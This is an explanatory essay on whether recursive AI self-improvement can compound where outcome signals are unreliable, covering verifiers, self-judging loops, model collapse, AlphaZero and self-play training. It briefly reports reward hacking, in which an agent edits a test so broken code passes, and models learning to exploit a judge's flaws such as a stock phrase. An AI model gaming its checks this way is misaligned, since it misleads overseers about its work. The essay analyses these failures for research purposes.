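# Can AI self-improvement compound on tasks without reliable outcome signals?

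## Outcome signals, improvement loops and what compounding means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. AI research includes plenty of work whose success is easy to measure and plenty whose success is hard to judge. An engineer who wants a program to run faster can time it before and after a change and know in seconds whether the change worked. A researcher who proposes a new direction for a field may wait a year to learn whether it was a good one, and colleagues may still disagree then. AI systems have improved fastest where success is easy to measure, such as in board games, formal proofs and code that comes with tests. It is much less settled whether they can keep improving one another where success is hard to judge.

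### Signals, verifiers and proxies

An outcome signal is information, produced after an attempt, about whether it achieved what somebody wanted. The stopwatch reading is an example. A verifier is anything that scores an attempt, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a trained model or a person. Some writers use the word only for programs that give exact verdicts, but the broad sense makes it easier to compare loops, because a person or a model can do the scoring in one loop that a program does in another.

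Many verifiers are proxy evaluators, whose score stands in for the real goal and can differ from it. A test suite, for example, stands in for working software. Philipp Schmid's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of an agent that can get a passing grade either by repairing the code or by changing the test so that broken code passes. Raising the score without achieving the goal is called reward hacking.

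Verifiers also make ordinary mistakes. Accepting a wrong solution is usually more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it puts an error among the examples from which the next model learns, while a wrong rejection only wastes an attempt. *Veritas* (2026) studied software that writes verifiers for AI agents' tasks and found that the generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. But the study used benchmarks where a program can run the agent's work and where official verdicts exist for comparison, and there are no official verdicts on research directions.

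Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, while others are as hard or harder to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test on a population. Wei lists five properties that make a task well suited to training AI: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks true quality, and the score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. From these he derives a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

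Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all of these were easy to check. But he also remarks that benchmarks that are hard to check are unlikely to become popular. This weakens the inference, because if researchers mostly use benchmarks that are easy to check, most recorded successes will be on those benchmarks, however well AI does on other tasks.

Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, a competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key. An improvement loop that uses the key still relies on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

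### An ordering of signals

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, arranges outcome signals in four levels by reliability.

| Signal | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | proof checkers, type systems | cover few tasks |
| Execution feedback | tests, compilers, benchmarks | a program can pass its tests and still be wrong |
| Learned judges | reward models, language models that grade answers | no better than the judge's own competence, and open to gaming |
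| Self-assessment | a model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | cheapest, and easiest to game |

Going down the table, the signals cover more tasks but become less reliable. A proof checker, at the top, is sound by construction, so a loop that uses one can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Self-assessment, at the bottom, can be used on any task. Most of the research work people would like to automate is towards the bottom. An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A rubric makes the judge's reasons easier to inspect, but the judge can still be wrong.

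According to the survey, gains from self-improvement are more convincing where the signal ranks higher in this ordering. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". That caution is warranted, because the collection of papers partly reflects the choice of search terms and the deliberate addition of papers in some areas. The survey also suggests that researchers favor topics with verifiers that are easy to run, because experiments there are quick and easy to publish. If so, some of the pattern reflects where researchers have put the most effort. A strong signal also doesn't guarantee lasting gains. The survey describes training on code in which performance improved and then collapsed, even though a program could check the reward.

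*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes a bolder claim. The first of its five "laws" is that verification, not capability, sets the frontier of self-improvement. It supports this law by comparing how many loops people have ever closed in each of twenty-two domains, and explains the pattern by arguing that people build loops where closing them is cheap. The comparison is good evidence about what builders choose, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone spent heavily on a loop with a poor signal.

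The survey describes a more direct test, the Mirror Loop study. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, with no outside information, on four families of tasks. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent. Adding one verification step at the third round made the answers change more again. The experiment measured how much the text changed, not how good it was, so it supports only the modest conclusion that self-criticism alone tends to end in rewording. It also didn't update the models' weights, and the results might differ with training.

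### The training loop and the research loop

Two quite different processes go by the name of self-improvement, and evidence about one does not transfer automatically to the other.

The smaller process is the training loop. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program finds that three of the final answers match the answer key. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in those three attempts more probable on similar problems. Many methods also make the steps in the five failed attempts less probable. The model gets no better solutions than the ones it wrote, so the gain comes from sorting its attempts. The loop repeats this process over thousands of problems, then starts again with the adjusted model. In each round, the model generates attempts, a verifier scores or filters them, and the model trains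 on the results. When a program can check the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In self-play, the model also produces its own opponents or problems.

Even a perfect answer key is a limited training signal. One of the three correct attempts may have reached its answer by luck, through bad reasoning, and training will strengthen that reasoning along with the good. If all eight attempts had failed, there would have been no success to strengthen. Without a key, training can instead reward whichever answer the model gives most often. If the five failed attempts share one wrong answer, that becomes the majority answer, and training makes the mistake more likely.

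Such training might give the model new abilities, or it might only make the model produce reliably what it could already produce sometimes, which is called amplification. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these possibilities in a deliberately simple setting, an agent that repairs small logic programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, counterexample feedback let the agent reach accepted solutions with fewer calls to the verifier but did not change the set of tasks it could solve. Changing the agent's permissions made a new task solvable, and Lu proved that no program allowed under the old rules could have solved it. The experiment shows that success rates can rise without any new ability, though a setting this simple can't show which kind of gain large language models make.

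The research loop, in which AI systems do the work of AI research, is larger and slower. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that become better and faster at research as an expanded research workforce, which produces still better systems and so expands again. A new generation may need a training run of three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model in the meantime. Research loops contain training loops, because much of AI researchers' work is running them. But a model can become far better at problems with answer keys without any person or AI system becoming better at deciding what to train next.

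Researchers disagree about how good the outcome signals in AI research are. Chan and colleagues are fairly optimistic because the work happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and lets an AI agent quickly test whether a change helped. According to the July survey, the results of carrying out research can be checked by running code and benchmarks, but choosing its direction has no such check and remains up to humans.

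The survey then divides the choice of direction into two parts. The first, judging a proposed direction, resembles verification, and researchers can at least compare a model's judgements with those of expert reviewers. The second is coming up with directions and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. This second part doesn't fit anywhere in the ordering of signals, because the ordering takes the goal as given. For example, a proof checker can confirm a proof whether or not anyone needed the theorem.

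These two accounts are compatible as descriptions. Chan and colleagues include hard-to-automate tasks among the possible obstacles and concede that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard and how much they would slow everything else. The disagreement depends on the size of that slowdown, and comparatively little has been published on it. The survey counts 340 papers on training loops and 139 on automated research.

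### When improvement compounds

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of a runaway loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

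Good's argument depends on somebody being able to recognise the better machine, because a designer that cannot tell a better design from a worse one cannot choose which machine should do the next round of designing. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that in practice the process may halt after the first loop if an AI does not know whether what it has developed is good or bad. Good's ultraintelligent machine may by definition be superb at judging designs, but this definition assumes the ability that needs explaining and does not show how the systems that would have to come before it could judge theirs.

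Besides the gap over recognition, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two other reasons to object to the word "unquestionably". The explosion may not happen if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some scarce input limits the loop. They ask how much a one-unit rise in the capabilities of one generation of models raises the capabilities of the next.

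Invented numbers make the possibilities plain. Let each series give the improvement in one round of a loop, in any unit of capability.

| Pattern | Gain in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 10, 5, 2.5 | 17.5 | just under 20 |
| Steady | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Compounding | 10, 12, 14.4 | 36.4 | about 260 |

All three loops improve in every round and start with a gain of 10. In the fading series, each gain is half the one before, so the total never passes 20. The steady series gains 10 every round. In the compounding series alone, each gain makes the next one larger, here by a fifth. Most published loops run for only a few rounds. After three rounds, the steady total is 30 and the compounding total is 36.4, a gap that an imprecise measure of capability could easily hide.

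Whether progress appears to compound also depends on the unit of measurement. A gain of ten points per round on one scale may correspond to a constant percentage gain on another, so the same series can look steady in one measure and compounding in the other. Inputs matter more, because if a company doubles its computing power and staff each year, gains may grow for that reason alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

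Schmid's essay describes an AI agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on improving the software around a language model called Kimi K3, and the number of benchmark tasks solved rose from 69 to 79 out of 89. The changes were lasting, so the agent did more than retry failed tasks. But the result doesn't show whether the updated system was any better at finding its next improvement, which recursion requires. Schmid adds the condition that later rounds should use a harder test that the system still cannot cheat. Compounding doesn't strictly need a harder test, since improvement could speed up on a fixed one, at least until the system ran out of tasks to solve.

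Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate successors tends to select one that scored well partly by luck, so its score will overstate its quality. Lu therefore requires additional conditions before a successor's score counts as evidence that it will do better in use.

We therefore need evidence on two questions about loops without reliable outcome signals. Does such a loop improve anything, as measured by a test it did not use to select or train its successors? And does the improvement help the next round, so that later gains are larger than earlier ones with the same people and computing power?

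## What theory says about a model that trains on its own judgement

In the simplest loop without an outside signal, a language model answers each question many times, grades its own answers and trains on the ones it graded well. Whether the model improves depends on how well it grades, and since 2024 several groups have worked out that dependence mathematically.

### The generation–verification gap

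Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the model that writes answers f and the verifier that scores them g. The verifier may be the same model with a different prompt. In the simplest version of their loop, f trains only on the answers that g scores above a threshold.

The generation–verification gap is the improvement that comes from the selection alone:

gap(f, g) = J(f after selection by g) − J(f)

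J is the true average quality of a model's answers, such as the share that match a key only the experimenters hold. If 30 per cent of a model's answers are right, and 45 per cent of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues compute the gap before any training, because training can raise scores for other reasons. In one experiment, two models improved by more than the gap in the first round because they also learned the answer format the benchmark required.

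One round of training is certain to help if three conditions hold. The model's answers to the same question must vary in quality, since selecting among identical answers changes nothing. The gap must be positive. The trained model must also come close to the quality of the selected answers. If it falls short by at most ε, true quality rises by at least the gap minus ε.

The hardest premise to meet is the positive gap. It holds if, on every question, the verifier's scores tend to rise with true quality among the answers this particular model writes. A verifier that is good in general can still fail this condition, because it may miss the specific mistakes this model makes.

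To see where the gap is positive, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a zero or negative gap under nearly every way of scoring, even though they got some answers right. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model with 72 billion parameters that answered 41 per cent of them correctly. A model that never learned a fact apparently can't recognise it either. On small Sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter model had a gap of 17 points despite getting only 9 per cent right, while smaller models of the same family had practically none. Checking a Sudoku is easy in principle, but the model still has to be able to do it. Models have improved since 2024, so the sizes at which a gap appears are out of date, but the difference between trivia and puzzles probably still holds.

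Song and colleagues also had one model grade another's answers. A better verifier widened the gap, and a better generator narrowed it, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. When one model does both jobs, improving it therefore has opposing effects on the gap. Under certain scoring methods, models pretrained with more compute had a larger gap relative to the room left for improvement, which is somewhat encouraging. But when the same model went through successive rounds of self-training on mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

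### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve by training on judgement it already has. Self-training makes the model more likely to give the responses it already rates highly, a process the paper calls sharpening. The rating can be any score that comes from the model alone, such as a grade it gives itself or the probability it assigns to the whole response.

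A model can rate a response highly and still fail to produce it, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts its response with word A 60 per cent of the time and word B 40 per cent. After A, it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each of those full responses has a probability of 20 per cent. After B, it chooses the same continuation nine times out of ten, so that full response has a probability of 36 per cent. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to A and misses the most likely response, which starts with B. For long texts, finding the most likely response can be computationally intractable, while scoring an existing response takes little compute. One remedy is to sample many responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Training on the responses kept this way teaches the model to produce similar ones without the search.

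This account relies on two premises. The first is coverage, meaning that the original model puts enough probability on good responses. If a good response appears once in a thousand attempts, it takes about a thousand attempts to get one. Huang and colleagues prove that training on the best-scoring samples succeeds when coverage is sufficient, and that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unlikely responses.

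The other premise is that the responses the model rates highly are good. The theorems don't establish this, because they only address how efficiently training reaches responses the model rates highly. Huang and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question. They cite earlier successes of self-training, and in their own tests, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. This evidence supports the premise for the kinds of reasoning problems they tested, but it gives little information about tasks such as choosing a research direction, where a model's confidence may be unrelated to quality.

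### What a judge's errors do to the loop

How much a model improves depends on the judge. In an invented example, a model gets 30 per cent of its answers right, and the judge passes 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 66 per cent of the 410 it passes are right. If the next model reproduces that mix exactly, it starts the second round with 66 per cent of its answers right.

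The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Each round multiplies them by the ratio of the pass rates for right and wrong answers, here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.

Now suppose that on some questions the judge has a misconception, and passes only 30 per cent of right answers but 60 per cent of wrong ones. The ratio is then 0.5, so the odds of a right answer halve each round. In the last row of the table, the judge is reliable on 80 per cent of questions and has this kind of misconception on the other 20 per cent.

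| Questions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reliable | 30% | 66% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Judge systematically wrong | 30% | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| Mixture of the two | 30% | 56% | 74% | 79% |

The mixed loop's accuracy levels off at about 80 per cent, however many rounds it runs. An experimenter who saw only the judge's verdicts would notice nothing wrong, because the pass rate also rises on the misjudged questions, from 51 to 58 per cent over the three rounds.

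Random error in the judge slows improvement but doesn't set a ceiling on it. If a judge passes 60 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones on every question, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of only 1.2 per round, and the model takes 25 rounds instead of three to climb from 30 to 97.5 per cent. Systematic error does set a ceiling, and going beyond it requires a judge that is right about the remaining questions.

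Even the reliable judge doesn't make the gains compound. Accuracy rises by 36, 24 and then 8 points, which is the fading pattern. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit, may be a fairer measure. It rises by the same amount each round. Progress would speed up only if the judge also improved from round to round, so that the factor of 4.5 grew. This could happen if a model that gets better at answering also gets better at judging. The vanishing gap in Song and colleagues' experiments is evidence against this, at least for models that train only on their own verdicts.

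The same arithmetic applies when a majority vote among the model's own answers replaces the judge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) calculates that a full step of such training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous version. This factor is above one, so the most common answer becomes more likely whether or not it is right. Assuming that the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the paper concludes that the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time. This conclusion is firmer for full steps than for the partial steps of real training, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below certainty.

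All these calculations treat each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can change its answers to others, for better or worse. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, with its own confidence as the reward, on each of six problems where the response it scored highest was usually wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two other problems.

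### Learning from noisy verifiers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, carry the analysis over to GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares the reward of each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same question, then makes the above-average attempts more probable and the others less so. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let Y be the share of right answers the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. In the simplest version of their model, p changes over time at the rate

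dp/dt = −η (Y / σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the rewards. Only Y can be negative, so its sign decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. For the reliable judge in the example, Y is 0.7, and on the misjudged questions it is −0.3. The factor p² (1 − p)² is zero when the model never gets a question right, so training can't create a kind of answer that had no probability at the start. Learning is fastest at intermediate difficulty, which for a perfect verifier means questions the model gets right about half the time.

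Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as Y is positive, noise changes how fast a model learns but not how well it eventually performs. They estimate that a verifier with a Y of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. To test the theory, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted the verifier's verdicts. As predicted, accuracy on problems outside the training set rose when Y was positive and fell when it was negative.

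The claim that noise only slows training assumes enough training time and no penalty for moving away from the original model, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. Developers often use such a penalty, and it makes training settle at a level that depends on Y, so more steps may not close the gap. Wrong acceptances also did more harm than wrong rejections in Rad and colleagues' experiments. With Y at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a smaller effect from errors. The best average reward during training was 0.892 when the verifier made each kind of error 5 per cent of the time, and 0.869 at 30 per cent. But these runs used a single random seed, and a best score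 partly reflects luck.

A bigger limitation is that the equation describes only errors that don't depend on how an answer looks. Real judges make errors that do, such as favoring certain phrases, and a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi find no comparable theory for errors of this kind.

The worked example can at least show why they are dangerous. Suppose the reliable judge also passes every wrong answer that contains a certain stock phrase, and that 1 per cent of wrong answers contain it at the start. A test before the first round would barely detect the flaw, because the judge would pass 20.8 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20. Accuracy rises to 96 per cent by the fifth round. But wrong answers with the phrase always pass, while right answers pass only 90 per cent of the time, so the wrong answers with the phrase become more common relative to right answers in every round.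 By round 36, they make up more than half of all answers. These numbers are invented too, but the same rise and fall occurs in experiments with trained judges, where it is called over-optimization. A judge's average error rate at the start is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the model will be after many rounds.

Training can correct for known error rates. Averaged over many attempts, the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by Y, so subtracting the rate of wrong acceptances from each reward and dividing by Y recovers the true difference. The correction becomes unstable as Y approaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a less demanding approach for mathematics, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected, and training adjusts for the estimated rate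 of wrong rejections. Correcting for error rates works when the errors are unrelated to the model's own beliefs. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates as input. A model that judges itself is likely to make errors of that kind.

### Model collapse

Without a judge, a model trains on whatever it writes. When each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the models can lose variety and quality. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this effect, known as model collapse, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*.

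Repeated sampling is enough to cause it. Suppose that one sentence in a hundred uses a rare construction, and that a model learns this frequency exactly. It then writes 100 sentences as the training text for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the construction is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor's training text lacks the construction, and so does every later model's. In other cases the sample contains two or three examples, and the construction becomes more common. The frequency stays the same on average, but once it reaches zero it can't recover. Eventually, the construction disappears in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case every sentence uses it.

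Rad and colleagues compare the chance fluctuations in training with a verifier to genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. A verifier doesn't fully protect variety, because it rejects only wrong answers. In their model, the most common correct approach to a problem crowds out the others even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Song and colleagues saw variety shrink in practice. After several rounds of self-training, single attempts were more reliable, but the chance that at least one of a large number of attempts was right had fallen. This loss could matter more in research than on a mathematics test, because an unusual approach is sometimes the valuable one in research.

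Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the original data can be kept. They proved for linear regression, a simple statistical model, that errors keep growing if each generation's data replace the previous data, but stay below a fixed limit if the new data are added to the old. In the sentence example, the rare construction can never disappear from the training set if the original 100 sentences are always kept in it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a less reassuring result from 2024, that even a tiny proportion of polluted data can cause collapse, in the sense that enlarging the training set no longer improves the model. This is a milder problem than losing parts of the language.

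Keeping real data protects what the first model knew, but a loop needs more than that to improve. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) argues that selecting generated data with a verifier can prevent collapse, even if the verifier is imperfect. This works only if the verifier's verdicts favour better data, as in the worked example.

### Can a closed loop create information?

A more general argument would rule out self-improvement however the training loop is designed. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, an output that depends on an unknown fact only through a set of data can't be more informative about that fact than the data are. A model that trains only on its own output is processing what it already contains, so on this argument it can't learn anything new.

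*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes a strong position of this kind, stating in its subtitle that self-improvement is not near without a different approach to building models. But it also accepts that more computation can improve access to a fixed stock of information. This undermines the general argument, because a model that gets better at using the information it already contains has improved.

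*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to classical information theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so playing the game would add no information. For anyone else, the best moves are very hard to find. AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, yet by standard measures of information it learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information. The paper adds that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

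The inequality still limits what a model can learn about the outside world in a closed loop. A model can't work out the outcome of an unpublished clinical trial if nothing in its training data bears on it. It can get better at working out what follows from information it already has, as a chess player does. The difference between trivia and Sudoku in Song and colleagues' experiments fits this division, because the answer follows from the question only in Sudoku.

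Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, try to detect when a self-training loop has nothing more to extract. They fit a small model to the text from one round and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. In a 15-round run where a 4-billion-parameter model wrote and answered its own mathematics questions, this measure of novelty reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. They report the same pattern for five other methods. The measure may be a useful warning that a loop is running out of new material, but a high value isn't proof of learning, since random text is also hard to predict.

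AlphaZero shows that a closed loop can produce great skill, but it had a perfect verifier, because the rules determine who won each game. It therefore refutes the general information argument, but it doesn't show that a model can do the same using its own judgement. Research questions in mathematics can resemble chess when the answer follows from the axioms and a program can check the proof. Many other research questions depend on experimental results. A loop that runs experiments isn't closed, because each result adds outside information, so the inequality puts no fixed limit on what the system can learn.

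## Training experiments where answers can be checked

If self-improvement through training can compound at all, it is most likely to do so on tasks with reliable scores, such as board games, formal proofs and problems with answer keys.

### How AlphaZero's loop worked

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018), has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. The loop then goes as follows:

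1. Before each move, the program explores about 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, and uses the network to estimate who is winning at the end of each continuation.
2. It plays one of the moves the search explored most, then does the same for the other side, until the rules end the game in a win, a loss or a draw.
3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results.
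4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The loop works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network alone evaluates only the current position, while the search combines hundreds of the network's evaluations of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program with a similar loop. Its network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and this gap is 2,130 points. The network can therefore learn from the search as it would from a much stronger player, without anyone supplying one.

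A search that relied only on the network's estimates could reinforce a misconception, as the biased judge did in the previous section's worked example. The exact rules keep this from continuing indefinitely, because if the network overrates a kind of position, games from such positions keep ending in defeat and training lowers the estimate.

How much a player can learn from wins and losses also depends on the opponent. A beginner who lost every game to a champion would learn little about which moves were good, and so would an expert who won every game against a random player. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. The result of a game stays just as certain however strong the players become.

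AlphaZero's design is about as close to compounding as a training loop gets, because a better network improves the search, and a better search produces better examples for training the next network. Even so, its published Elo curve for chess rises steeply and then flattens. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program used for comparison, after about 300,000 training steps and gained much less in the remaining 400,000. The slowdown may come from chess itself, since strong programs draw more often as they approach perfect play. The Elo scale doesn't explain it, because the scale has no upper limit.

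### Mathematics, code and formal proofs

Like AlphaZero, RLVR on mathematics or code checks results automatically, but it usually trains on a fixed set of problems, without search or an opponent. The gains can still be very large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that RLVR raised a model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, without any worked solutions to imitate.

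Reinforcement learning also improves smaller models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 27.5 across six mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning. A version trained on 8,500 problems averaged 38.5, and one trained on 57,000 averaged 41.6. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding problems.

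An answer can match the answer key even when the reasoning behind it is unsound. Formal proof systems such as Lean avoid this problem because a program checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a network to suggest proof steps in Lean and a search to explore them, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. Training on the proofs it finds then improves the network. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines search with exact checking of the results.

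AlphaProof needs a stock of problems to train on because mathematics doesn't supply an opponent. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Even a bad translation could be useful for practice, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. For the hard ones, it also generated variants and trained on them while working. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI Achieves Silver-Medal Standard Solving International Mathematical Olympiad Problems* (2024), some solutions took up to three days, and people had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. Accuracy mattered in those translations because Lean can check a proof but not whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

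### Models that write their own problems

A model that keeps improving will eventually find a fixed set of problems too easy. Absolute Zero addresses this by having one model both write and solve the problems. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. The model proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one missing part, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples. The interpreter also checks the answers. It rejects proposed programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

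The model earns a reward for writing problems at a useful level of difficulty. If it solves a problem in a share r of its attempts, the reward for having written the problem is

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore gets a reward of 0.75, while one solved in every attempt or in none gets zero. The formula gives the highest reward to problems the model almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. In Rad and colleagues' theory, learning with a perfect verifier is fastest when the model succeeds in about half its attempts.

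The results, as averages over code and mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model trained only on coding problems it had written itself, but the training carried over to mathematics, where it gained 15.2 points. Two other models with the same starting point, trained on 22,000 coding problems that people had collected, gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics.

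Absolute Zero's results are less impressive when compared with those of standard training. It raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 39.8 to about 47, but the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 46.7 without it. Standard training might therefore have produced much of the same gain. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released Absolute Zero models scored 5.1 and 8.5 per cent on logic puzzles, compared with 18.1 per cent for the instruction-following version.

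Larger models gained more, but the difference seems to come from their size and not from how well they already performed, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models started with almost the same score. Compounding would instead require a model of fixed size to gain more later in training than earlier. On tasks similar to its practice problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps. The larger ones kept improving, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that the improvement sped up.

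*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes the interpreter and starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger receives a higher reward when the Solver's answers to the same problem disagree. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of these problems, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. The training loop never checks these answers, although they could be checked.

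The first version of *R-Zero* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. Huang and colleagues report on the project's page that an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests. But the training data got worse as the problems got harder. VentureBeat reports that 79 per cent of the majority answers were correct in the first round and only 63 per cent in the third, judged against a stronger model. This decline is predictable because the design rewards the Challenger for finding problems on which the Solver's answers differ, and a majority vote is least reliable on those problems. AlphaZero and Absolute Zero don't have this problem, since the winner of a game is just as certain when the opponent is stronger and the interpreter stays accurate on harder programs.

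Three rounds are too few to show the long-term results of such a loop. In the 15-round run described in the previous section, where a model also wrote and answered its own questions, accuracy began to decline only well after the third round. How well these methods work also depends on the task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *From RLVR to RLSVR* that existing self-play methods gave only marginal gains on summarization and creative writing.

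### Amplification or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only amplifies existing ones. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, the original model should match the trained one given enough attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves one of them in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts, where one success is enough to count a problem as solved, the original model averages 96 per cent because it will probably solve the harder problem at least once. The trained model averages only 50 per cent because it never solves that problem.

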